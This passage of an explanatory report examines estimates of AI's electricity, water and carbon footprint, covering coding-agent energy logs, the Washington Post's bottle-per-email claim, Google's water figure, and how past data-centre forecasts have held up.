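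The KAIST team also multiplied its result up to a total of 198.9 gigawatts, about half of average American electricity use. Financial News reported that this would take 1.37 billion agent requests a day, but at 348.41 Wh per request the correct number is 13.7 billion. To reach that total, everyone's requests would have to go to agents as demanding as the one tested. Multiplying up a figure from the most demanding set-up gives too high a total, whereas using a median usually gives too low a one.

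### Coding agents

The best evidence about agents in everyday use comes from programmers' logs. Bahi's database gives 150 Wh for one coding-agent task, based entirely on Hausfather's log of his own use. It gives 2,150 Wh for a programmer's full day of work with coding agents. Bahi calls these the least certain values in the database, because they rest on two people's logs and on energy rates taken from other estimates.

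Fast Company Middle East printed Hausfather's figure as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times too high, next to a comparison (600 times a chatbot query) that fits only watt-hours. The magazine also called it the figure for his median prompt, which is probably wrong too. His range of 60 to 290 Wh matches his total electricity use divided by his number of prompts, so it is a range for the mean, which can be multiplied up to a total, at least for his own use.

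Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, separately estimated his energy use from his spending. Wickham, a software developer, had spent $5,871 on coding agents in a little over six months. He started with a server running Kimi K3, an open model. At three-quarters load, the server draws 17.5 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use, and processes 93 billion tokens a month, or 0.14 kWh per million tokens. He paid $0.69 per million tokens for that model, so each dollar bought about 0.2 kWh. He applied this rate to all his spending, including on models whose developers publish nothing about their energy use, and got about 1,200 kWh. That is equivalent to 2,200 kWh a year, a tenth of what his house uses.

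Wickham himself doubts the step from dollars to energy, since a developer can charge more for a model without using more electricity to run it. His logs allow a check, because they record about six billion tokens, which would use about 840 kWh at Kimi K3's 0.14 kWh per million. But more than 97% of those tokens were text that the model had already processed and was rereading from storage, which takes far less computing than reading it fresh. Bahi lists separate rates for rereading, reading and writing, from an analyst named Couch, and at those rates the same tokens would use only about 340 kWh. No AI company discloses how much energy rereading takes. Wickham's agents may therefore account for anything from 3% to 10% of his household electricity, and none of these estimates includes the energy used to train the models or make the chips.

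### A small share of a household, a large total

Many people have cited the low energy figures for a chatbot prompt to argue that individuals need not worry about their own use, and the evidence supports them for ordinary chat. Even at Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh a message, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its energy use.

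In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, the writer Andy Masley argued that chatbots "right now are not a serious climate issue" and that people should weigh them against driving, meat and fossil-fuel power stations. He is right that giving up ordinary chatbot use would do very little for the climate. He also wrote that "future AI will be a problem", and he supports pressing companies to disclose more.

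Hausfather, in his post on Skeptical Science, found these reassuring numbers hard to reconcile with AI's huge total electricity use. Both can be true because ordinary chat is a small part of that total. ChatGPT has roughly a billion weekly users. If each sends 26 messages a week at the simulated mean of 0.8 Wh per message, the messages draw about 120 megawatts on average. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts, more than a hundred times as much. The rest must go to other uses, such as training and experiments, other companies' products, video, and agents, but no company publishes the split.

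Bahi illustrates how quickly agents could change this. A billion people who each asked for 20 short answers a day would draw about 0.3 gigawatts. If each also gave an agent ten tasks a day, the total would be 63 gigawatts, about the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi's figures are meant to show scale and make no allowance for better efficiency, and few people use agents that heavily now. But power demand from data centres has been roughly doubling every year, according to Ostrovsky, and growth in the size and use of models has outweighed the savings from efficiency.

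The same shift appears within one household. Twenty messages a day to a free chatbot use about 12 Wh, or 0.04% of the average American household's electricity. One coding task a day adds about 0.5%. Wickham's agents would use about a fifth of the household's electricity, or 6% if rereading is counted at the lower rates.

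## How was the figure of a bottle of water per email reached?

The Washington Post published the claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email in September 2024, with calculations by Shaolei Ren, who later objected to Google's water figure. The bottle figure, like most figures for the water behind a chatbot's answer, came from estimating the electricity needed and multiplying it by the water that evaporates for each kilowatt-hour. Any error in the electricity estimate therefore carries over to the water figure.

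The Post's calculation assumed that a 100-word email takes 140 Wh of electricity, which was probably dozens of times too high, and perhaps hundreds. Ren now calls the estimate outdated. Even if the electricity figure had been right, only about an eighth of the bottle would have evaporated in the data centre. The rest would have evaporated at power stations and from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

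### A bottle for 10 to 50 answers

Ren's earlier estimate was much lower. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023, later revised), Li, Yang, Ren and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 used a 500-millilitre bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers. They assumed up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. GPT-3's developers had said that the model used about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages, or 4 Wh a page, and the team took 4 Wh as the server electricity for one request.

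They then counted water in two places. Microsoft, whose data centres ran GPT-3, reported that its American sites evaporated an average of 0.55 litres for cooling per kilowatt-hour of server electricity. American power generation evaporated 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, and each kilowatt-hour at the server needed 1.17 from the grid:

$$0.004 \text{ kWh} \times (0.55 + 1.17 \times 3.14) \text{ litres per kWh} = 0.0169 \text{ litres}$$

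The estimate is 16.9 millilitres of water per answer, 2.2 in the data centre and 14.7 in generating the electricity, so a bottle covers about 30 answers. Most of the range comes from location, with a bottle covering 66 answers in Texas but only 10 in Washington state.

The same method gave 5.4 million litres for training GPT-3, including 700,000 for cooling. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, an OpenAI employee who blogs as hauntsaninja (2025) pointed out that the electricity figure for training already included the building's overhead. Li's team had added it again, making the training total about 17% too high.

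### From thirty answers to one email

Fortune's *How much water does AI use* gives the Post's result as 519 millilitres, or about one bottle, for a 100-word email written by GPT-4. The earlier estimate was one bottle for about 30 answers.

The water rates had not changed. Tom's Hardware's *Using GPT-4 to generate 100 words consumes up to 3 bottles of water* reports that the Post's figures ranged from 235 millilitres in Texas to 1,408 in Washington state. These and the national figure of 519 millilitres are each about 30 times Li's value for the same place, so all three must use the same new energy figure. Working backwards from the national figure gives 123 Wh at the server, or 144 Wh with the building's overhead, which matches the 0.14 kWh that the Post published.

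The Post also calculated that 16 million Americans each writing one such email a week for a year would require 435,235,476 litres of water, according to TechRepublic's *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle of Water*. The nine digits make the total look very precise, but any error in the 140 Wh figure carries over into it.

### Could an email use 140 Wh?

The Post's figure is far above other estimates, including those for much longer answers:

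| Request | Energy | The Post's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with 100,000 tokens of input (Epoch AI) | 40 Wh | 3.5 times |
| Falcon-180B, an open model about the size of GPT-3, medium-length request (cited by Li and colleagues) | 16 Wh | 9 times |
| BLOOM, without batching | 4 Wh | 35 times |
| ChatGPT in early 2023 (de Vries) | 2.9 Wh | 48 times |
| "Average" ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 410 times |
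| GPT-4o, 500-token answer (Epoch AI) | 0.3 Wh | 470 times |

Some of these figures appeared after the Post's article, but the BLOOM and de Vries figures came before it. The published estimates that reach 140 Wh, such as Hausfather's for coding prompts, are for agents.

Prices provide another check. At GPT-4o's prices in January 2025, hauntsaninja calculated, a 100-word email cost a customer 0.06 to 0.12 cents. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.14 kWh would cost OpenAI 0.84 cents, or 7 to 14 times what the customer paid. The Post's figure was for the older GPT-4, which had cost about six times as much, but even then the electricity would have cost more than the 0.72 cents OpenAI charged. As an OpenAI employee, hauntsaninja has an obvious interest in the matter, but anyone can repeat the calculation from public prices.

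According to the same post, the figure is 175 times the rate in the paper on which the Post relied. Dividing 140 Wh by 4 Wh gives only 35, but the post compares energy per word, and the 4 Wh originally covered a 500-word page while the email had 100 words. Li's team had applied the page's energy to a shorter answer to allow for reading the question and for the rest of the server.

### Masley's reconstruction

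Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, writes that Ren never published the method behind the 140 Wh, and tries to reconstruct it from remarks that Ren made on a podcast. The reconstruction is Masley's inference, not Ren's account:

1. Ren said that people commonly believed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, and that he had worked from the energy use of small open models.
2. He said that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. At 273 Wh a mile, that is 137 Wh per email.
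3. A later paper by Ren's team put Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at 17 Wh for 500 words. A 150-word email would take 5.1 Wh.
4. GPT-4's rumoured size was 26 times Llama's, and 26 times 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh.

The second step is strong evidence, because it uses Ren's own comparison and comes within a few watt-hours of the Post's number. The last two steps are weaker. Ren also said that two emails written by Llama would fully charge an iPhone 16 Pro, whose battery holds 13.9 Wh. Starting from that remark gives about 178 Wh, so the close match depends on the email length Masley chose.

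If the reconstruction is right, the largest identifiable mistake was scaling energy with GPT-4's total size. The 1.8 trillion figure came from a leak in which GPT-4 was also described as a mixture-of-experts model with about 280 billion parameters active for each token, which is four times Llama's size rather than 26 times. OpenAI never confirmed the leak, but anyone who accepted its total had reason to accept its active parameter count too.

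Masley thinks the Llama figure was also too high. It came from a Microsoft experiment, and later Microsoft research suggests that such tests can overstate commercial energy use by 4 to 20 times. He adds two smaller errors of about 1.5 times each, from scaling up the answer length and from reporting a 150-word email as a 100-word one. Multiplied together, the four errors would make the Post's figure 54 to 270 times too high and put the email at 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley acknowledges that the errors overlap, so the range is rough.

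### Ren's reply

In Nautilus' *How much of a problem is AI's water use*, Ren says the 2024 estimate is outdated because models have become more efficient. In correspondence with Masley, he called it "time-specific, assumption-based" and said it should not be used for ChatGPT in general. He now puts an average chatbot answer at about 15 millilitres, including the water used to generate the electricity.

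In a July 2026 interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley said that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". That goes further than Ren, who did not concede that the estimate was wrong for GPT-4 in 2024. But efficiency gains are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI published its 0.3 Wh estimate less than five months after the Post's article, for a model that OpenAI had already released when the article appeared.

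Ren's new figure is close to his first one. At the original paper's average American rates of water use, 15 millilitres implies about 3.5 Wh per answer, ten times what Altman reported. Ren and the companies therefore still disagree about electricity, though by much less than in 2024.

### Google's five drops

They also disagree about which water to count. Google's 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues describe as five drops, covers only cooling. Adding the water used to generate the electricity means multiplying the prompt's 0.24 Wh by the water evaporated for each kilowatt-hour generated:

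| Water evaporated per kWh generated | Added to the prompt | Total with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 litres (Texas) | 0.31 ml | 0.57 ml |
| 3.14 litres (US average used by Li and colleagues) | 0.75 ml | 1.01 ml |
| 4.52 litres (average for US data centres used by Masley) | 1.08 ml | 1.34 ml |
| 9.50 litres (Washington state) | 2.28 ml | 2.54 ml |

With the two national averages, the total is four to five times Google's figure. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, gets 1.62 millilitres because he rounds Google's 0.24 Wh up to 0.3. His rate comes from a report by the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Li's team quotes that rate as 4.35 litres. Masley reasonably complains that an article in The Verge quoted Ren accusing Google of "hiding the critical information" without telling readers how small the missing amount was.

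Google's comparison with earlier research was also misleading. Elsworth's team described 0.26 millilitres as orders of magnitude below an estimate of 50 millilitres by Li's team. The 50 was the top of a range and included water for electricity, as Ren objected, according to PC Gamer. For cooling water alone, Google's figure is 0.26 millilitres and Li's team's is 2.2, a factor of about 8. For total water, at the same American rate, the figures are 1.0 and 16.9, a factor of about 17. Google's figure is much lower on either basis, but not by the factor of 190 between 0.26 and 50.

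Experts disagree about whether the water used to generate electricity belongs in the total. Li and colleagues argue that it does, because companies routinely report the carbon emissions from generating the electricity they buy. Koomey, who worked on the Berkeley laboratory's report, told Undark (2025) that he increasingly thinks data-centre footprints should leave it out, because other industries' footprints usually do.

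Li's team counts evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which is why its figure for Washington state, with its many dams, is so high. Masley estimates that excluding this evaporation would cut the state's figure for a GPT-3 answer from 47.5 to about 5.5 millilitres. Most of that water would evaporate whether or not a data centre bought the electricity, so counting it reveals little about the effect of an extra prompt.

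### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Water withdrawn includes both the water that users consume and the water they later return. Withdrawal and consumption differ little in data-centre cooling, but American power stations withdraw about 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour and consume only 3.1.

Li's team projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. They projected that it would consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about an eleventh of the amount withdrawn. Both projections were also calculated from an energy estimate, de Vries's forecast that AI would use 85 to 134 TWh of electricity that year.

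Later writers have confused the two. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on AI and water, gives the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term Li's team uses for consumption unless it says otherwise. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in her book *Empire of AI* that AI could "consume" the larger amount, but has since changed the word to "use" (Hao, 2025).

### Why location matters more than the total

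A litre evaporated in a wet region does far less harm than one evaporated in a desert. Mytton told Transformer (*We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*) that data centres account for only 0.1% to 0.2% of global water use, and that water is a local problem. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites a study of the United States in which the West and Southwest have about 20% of the servers but about 70% of the industry's water footprint once each litre is weighted by local scarcity.

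A per-answer total can therefore rank places in the wrong order. In Li's table, a GPT-3 answer takes 47.5 millilitres of water in Washington state and 29.9 in Arizona. But cooling takes 3.8 millilitres in Washington and 6.5 in Arizona, the most of any American location listed.

Annual totals also don't show how much water data centres use on the hottest days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by Ren's group, estimates that American data centres could withdraw 0.6% to 1.1% of all the water that public systems supply in 2030. But data centres' peak daily use is often six times their average, and a water system must be able to meet the peak. When 6 million gallons (23 million litres) a day was requested for a proposed data centre in Newton County, Georgia, the water authority's representative replied that "we just don't have the water".

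*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that requested a peak of 700,000 gallons of water a day, about 30 times its average use of 23,000. Ren's slides for Vermont legislators, *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (2026), use the term "zero-water" for a Wisconsin data centre with the same ratio of peak to average use.

Operators can avoid evaporating water by using fans and chillers, but these need more electricity. According to sources used by Han's team, one company said that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana sites would cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% at summer peaks. A company that stopped using evaporative cooling would report using less water for cooling, but might cause more water to evaporate at power stations.

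### A thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

Hao's book also wrongly stated that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a town near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025) challenged the comparison. Hao replied to Masley in November 2025 and sent her source, and he concluded that she had read cubic metres as litres.

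Hao and her Chilean collaborator investigated and confirmed the error. In her correction of 17 December 2025, Hao explains that the government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the document understated the residents' water use a thousandfold. Google's environmental filing allowed up to 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion litres the residents used in 2019, not 1,045 times.

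Dividing the original figure by the population would have exposed the mistake. About 5.1 million litres a year shared among 88,000 people is 58 litres each, or 160 millilitres a day for drinking, cooking and washing. Hao accepts that this check would have prevented the error.

The corrected sentence says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley estimates its likely use at about 22% of the town's, because the 169 litres a second was a maximum. Hao kept the maximum because she found no agreed way to discount it, and because operators can later ask for more water, as Amazon did in the Spanish region of Aragon. Her wording accurately describes what the filing allowed, but it compares a year at the maximum rate with a year of the town's actual use. At that rate the site would have used 14.6 million litres a day, about 40% more than Google's biggest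 water user, a data centre in Iowa, consumed in 2024. Google halted the project in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change could affect the local aquifer.

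## How are national and global totals estimated, and how have forecasts fared?

Li's team could project AI's water use in 2027 only because de Vries had already forecast its electricity use. Governments, power companies and climate researchers need totals like his, but nobody measures them directly. Data centres have many owners, most of whom publish little about individual sites.

Most people now start from the IEA's totals. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, and its latest outlook expects about 1,000 TWh in 2030. Until about 2015, forecasters mostly guessed far too high, and since then several have guessed too low. That record is a reason to doubt the boldest forecasts for 2030, but it doesn't justify lowering the IEA's.

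Estimates of AI's emissions vary much more, from about 20 million tonnes a year to more than 600 million for the mid-2020s, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Counting servers

Most careful estimates of recent use count machines. Market-research firms track how many servers manufacturers ship, and researchers add up several years of shipments to get the number in use, $N$. They multiply it by the average power per server, $P$, by the 8,760 hours in a year and by PUE:

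$$E = N \times P \times 8{,}760 \times \mathrm{PUE}$$

A million AI servers rated at 10 kilowatts each would use 105 TWh a year at full power with a PUE of 1.2, or 63 TWh at 60% of full power. Outsiders rarely know how close to full power servers run or how long owners keep them. Forecasters also have to guess how many servers companies will buy, and that guess can cause much larger errors.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) instead starts with the power capacity of each very large American data center in 2024 and 2025 and estimates how much of that capacity was used. It puts emissions at 37 to 54 million tonnes of CO2, depending on how heavily the sites are assumed to have run.

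### Extrapolating traffic or computing

Another method takes today's electricity use, scales it up by the expected growth in data traffic or computing, and subtracts something for better efficiency:

$$E_t = E_0 \times \frac{D_t}{D_0} \times (1 - r)^t$$

$D$ is the amount of traffic or computing, $t$ is the number of years, and $r$ is the yearly fall in energy per unit. The result depends heavily on $r$ because the yearly falls compound. Data centres used about 194 TWh in 2010, and their traffic grew roughly tenfold by 2018. A forecaster who had foreseen that growth and assumed that energy per unit would fall by 10% a year would have predicted 835 TWh for 2018. The true figure was about 205 TWh, so energy per unit of traffic must have fallen by about 25% a year.

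Two Huawei researchers, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, extrapolated in this way in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015) and projected that data centres would use 2,967 TWh in 2030, with a best case of 1,137 TWh and a worst case of 7,933 TWh. The IEA's current outlook for 2030 is lower than their best case.

Traffic is also a poor measure of how much computing AI needs. Streaming a film moves a lot of data but needs little computing, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text that may need trillions of calculations. Extrapolating from traffic overestimated electricity use in the 2010s, but could easily underestimate AI's.

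### Working back from chip production

A few companies make nearly all AI chips, so their output is easier to estimate than the contents of thousands of data centres. In his 2023 article, de Vries used a projection that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. At 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use 85 TWh a year. At 10.2 kilowatts, the maximum for a server with eight H100s, they would use 134 TWh.

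As in his ChatGPT estimate, de Vries assumed that servers run at full power and left out cooling. He also left out servers sold in earlier years, and so far his range looks too low. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of it, or about 175 TWh. De Vries's range was for a year later, 2027.

De Vries-Gao has since based an estimate on an earlier stage of the supply chain, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for packaging, which joins an AI chip to its memory. In 2025 he estimated that AI hardware could be drawing 23 gigawatts by the end of that year, or about 200 TWh over a full year. This method counts a chip as soon as a factory could have made it, but the chip uses no electricity until its data centre has a power connection, and the IEA reports that connections are now a serious bottleneck.

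### Adding up grid connection requests

Adding up developers' applications for grid connections gives a large, concrete-looking number. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. If they drew that power constantly, they would use 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

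The IEA's global outlook lists 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is very close to the total for the British proposals alone. The UK is very unlikely to build that much, so most of its proposed sites will probably never exist.

Developers have good reasons to request more grid capacity than they need. An application reserves a place in the queue, and some developers apply in several places for one project. The IEA notes that data centres fill with servers gradually, that developers often request oversized connections at first, and that some projects will never go ahead. It tracked American projects designed to generate their own electricity from gas, and satellite images showed that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building.

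Queues for new power stations are just as unreliable. The Berkeley laboratory found that only about 14% of the capacity that applied to connect to American grids from 2000 to 2018 was running by the end of 2023. The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* makes the same objection to a study of planned American data centres. The study's upper estimate assumes that the industry grows nearly as fast as the most bullish forecasts.

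### The forecasts that were too high

In May 1999 Forbes magazine published *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They claimed that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills had made the underlying estimate in a report for the Greening Earth Society, a group set up by coal interests.

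Koomey, then at the Berkeley laboratory, led a group that checked the estimate item by item and replaced Mills's assumptions with measured power use where they could. They concluded that his figure for the internet was about eight times too high. In 2001 the group estimated that all American office and network equipment used 74 TWh, about 2% of the country's electricity. Mills's forecast was even less accurate. Koomey and Masanet estimated that all the world's computing equipment, including phones, laptops, networks and cryptocurrency, accounted for about 6% of electricity use in 2024.

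The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had better data when it reported to Congress in 2007. It estimated that American servers and data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as in 2000, and that on current trends they would use more than 100 TWh in 2011. The Berkeley laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014. The recession that began in late 2007 had cut purchases of servers, and companies had adopted software that lets one server do the work of several.

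The EPA's mistake was milder than Mills's, because the agency had published its scenario alongside others in which better efficiency would bring electricity use below its 2006 level. Koomey and Masanet write that the doubling between 2000 and 2005 prompted a strong focus on efficiency, so the EPA's warning may have helped prevent the outcome it described.

The best-known account of what happened next is *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, which Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues published in Science in 2020. They counted the world's servers, storage drives and network equipment and multiplied by the power each used. Between 2010 and 2018 the amount of computing rose by 550%, while electricity use rose by only 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year because servers improved, each one did more jobs, and companies moved work from small, wasteful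 server rooms to very large data centres.

Masanet's team thought further efficiency gains could let computing double again with almost no rise in electricity use. They also warned that those gains would run out and urged governments to prepare. Headlines gave more prominence to flat electricity use than to the warning. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a critique of efficiency claims about data centres and AI, cites a 2016 headline saying that energy use "plateaus" and a 2020 one saying that data centres weren't devouring the planet's electricity, "yet".

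### The forecasts that were too low

Electricity use by American data centres was already rising when the 2020 paper appeared. In 2016, the Berkeley laboratory had forecast that they would use 73 TWh in 2020. Its next national report, in December 2024, put their use at 76 TWh in 2018, already above the 2020 forecast, and at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The laboratory's researchers say growth resumed in 2017, as companies bought more servers and began installing large numbers of AI chips.

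The 2024 report gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) puts data centres at roughly 5% of American electricity in 2025, or a little over 200 TWh. From there, their use would have to grow about 17% a year to reach the bottom of the laboratory's range and about 40% a year to reach the top.

Forecasts for 2030 have also risen. In the 2024 white paper that spread the 2.9 Wh figure, EPRI estimated that data centres would use 4.6% to 9.1% of American electricity in 2030. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 9% to 17%, so its low estimate is roughly EPRI's high one.

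In January 2024 the IEA's central forecast was that data centres would use about 800 TWh in 2026. That looks about right, although headlines give the impression that the agency has backed down. Its widely reported warning that they could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026 came from near the top of a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, and it now expects about 1,000 TWh in 2030. The 2024 figures all included cryptocurrency mining, which Koomey and Masanet put at 0.5% to 1% of world electricity, or very roughly 140 to 280 TWh. Adding that to Gartner's 565 TWh for 2026 gives 705 to 845 TWh, a range that includes the IEA's central forecast.

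The same difference explains why the IEA seems to have published two values for 2022. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) quotes an IEA estimate of 240 to 340 TWh, which excludes cryptocurrency, while the IEA's January 2024 report gave 460 TWh, which includes it.

| Forecast | Forecast for | Value | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
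| Huber and Mills, 1999 | About 2009 | Half of US electricity, all digital equipment | About 6% of world electricity in 2024 | Far too high |
| EPA, 2007 | 2011 | Over 100 TWh, US | About 70 TWh in 2014 | About half too high |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015 | 2030 | 2,967 TWh, world | IEA now expects about 1,000 TWh | Probably about 3 times too high |
| Berkeley laboratory, 2016 | 2020 | 73 TWh, US | 76 TWh in 2018 | Too low |
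| De Vries, 2023 | 2027 | 85–134 TWh, AI servers | About 175 TWh in 2026 (Gartner) | Probably too low |
| IEA, January 2024 | 2026 | About 800 TWh, world, with cryptocurrency | Roughly 705–845 TWh | About right |
| EPRI, 2024 | 2030 | 4.6–9.1% of US electricity | Newer forecast of 9–17% | Probably too low |

The IEA's projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little since April 2025. It was 945 TWh that month and 950 TWh a year later, after use had grown by 17% in 2025, as the agency had predicted. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports a figure of about 1,000 TWh from the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

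The latest figure comes from the IEA's stated policies scenario. This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their pledges (Evans, 2026, *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*).

### Should past overestimates count against present forecasts?

People who distrust the new forecasts can point out that the old ones failed because forecasters underrated efficiency, and that this reason still applies. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, and Koomey and Masanet say computing is still far from its physical limits. They also see the industry turning to efficiency as power and chips run short, much as it did after 2005. Many of the planned data centres are speculative, and technology companies can no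 longer pay for all the construction from their own funds, so a fall in investors' confidence would slow it quickly.

But some of the savings of the 2010s can't be repeated. Companies have already moved much of their work out of small server rooms. Google's data centres, with a PUE of 1.09, could save at most another 8% of their electricity by eliminating overhead. Hardware efficiency is also improving more slowly. Koomey and Masanet report that computing per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards.

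Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, even though the energy needed per AI task is falling tenfold each year. If each task needed a tenth of the energy, these data centres must have done the equivalent of about 15 times as many of the previous year's tasks. In the 2010s, efficiency kept pace with demand and data centres' electricity use stayed flat. Anyone who expects that to happen again has to explain why efficiency gains did not offset the growth in demand in 2025.

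Spending also points to further growth. The IEA says that the largest technology companies' capital expenditure passed $400 billion in 2025 and would probably rise another 75% in 2026. Holmberg (2026) reports in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* that Google's emissions rose 16% in 2025.

None of this proves that growth will last until 2030. The EPA also extrapolated from observed growth, and a recession broke the trend within a year or two. Companies will run the equipment they bought in 2025 and 2026 for several years, so the forecasts for 2027 are fairly safe, but those for 2030 depend on future spending.

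To compare how much growth each forecast needs, the table uses 485 TWh in 2025 as the starting point for all of them. Kolasi's *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* lists the forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the consultancy McKinsey.

| Forecast for 2030 | Total | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA, November 2026 | About 1,000 TWh | 16% |
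| Gartner | Over 1,200 TWh | Over 20% |
| IMF | 1,500 TWh | 25% |
| McKinsey | Over 2,000 TWh | Over 33% |

The IEA's forecasts imply slightly slower growth than the 17% of 2025. Its April projection has the electricity used by AI-focused data centres tripling by 2030, which means growing by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate for those centres. The agency has already allowed for a marked slowdown, so discounting its figure again for the mistakes of 1999 or 2007 would count the same doubt twice. McKinsey's forecast would require growth at twice the 17% rate for five years, despite the shortages of grid connections, memory chips and turbines that the IEA describes. The old failures are a good reason to be sceptical of McKinsey's forecast.

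The IEA thinks that shortages have made the most aggressive scenarios less likely before 2030, but that after 2030 energy use could grow faster than it expects. Koomey and Masanet advise caution about all projections, including the modest ones.

### How much carbon does AI emit?

Emissions forecasts are more uncertain than electricity forecasts because they also depend on how much of a data centre's work is counted as AI, whether manufacturing is included, and how clean the electricity is assumed to be.

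*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts only emissions from the electricity that AI data centres use. It combines a list of individual sites with local electricity mixes to estimate emissions of 20.4 million tonnes for 2024 and project 68.7 million for 2030. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, De Vries-Gao estimated 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for AI in 2025. He couldn't be more precise because companies' environmental reports don't separate AI from other work.

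These two estimates are closer than they look, because electricity use by AI data centres grew fast between 2024 and 2025. The Star's *Data centres emitting more CO2 than thought* (2026) reports that the insurer Allianz Trade estimated emissions from all data centres at 286 million tonnes in 2025. That is 57% above the IEA's estimate, which implies an IEA figure of about 182 million tonnes. Allianz Trade put AI's share of data centre electricity at 15% to 20%, and Gartner expects 31% in 2026. Applying those shares to the IEA figure gives a rough estimate of 27 to 56 million tonnes for AI, which overlaps with de Vries-Gao's range.

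Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether estimates include manufacturing. Allianz Trade's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026) says most analyses look only at the electricity data centres use, and its own estimate adds life-cycle emissions. If this addition accounts for the whole 57% difference, embodied emissions make up 36% of the report's total. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a similar share, 30%, for computing and communications as a whole, including phones and laptops.

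*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) puts the embodied share of energy at about two thirds. At that share, counting manufacturing would triple an electricity-only total, while a 30% share would raise it by 43%. The share for AI depends on the grid, as it did for BLOOM, and chip makers still publish too little to pin it down.

The same paper shows how an estimate's scope can change when one study borrows from another. Its researchers wanted a starting value for AI's emissions in an economic model of climate change. They collected estimates for data centres around 2020, which ran from 38 to 330 million tonnes, treated them as a proxy for AI, and chose 220 million. The 330 million figure came from the IEA and also covers data transmission networks, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes clear. The starting value is higher than the IEA's estimate of emissions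 from all data centres in 2025, when AI was still a minority of their work. Including manufacturing could justify some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

Kolasi and Damiani's estimate is higher still. They attribute 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 to AI, or about 660 million tonnes. They include emissions from the wider supply chain, including Taiwan's chip factories, which run on a grid dominated by coal and gas.

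| Estimate | Year | Million tonnes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI climate trajectories* | 2024 | 20.4 | Electricity for AI data centres |
| De Vries-Gao | 2025 | 32.6–79.7 | Electricity for AI systems |
| IEA | 2025 | About 182 | Electricity for all data centres |
| Allianz Trade | 2025 | 286 | All data centres, with life-cycle emissions |
| Kolasi and Damiani | 2026 | About 660 | AI and its supply chain |

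### Vanderbauwhede, Joshi and the Waterloo study

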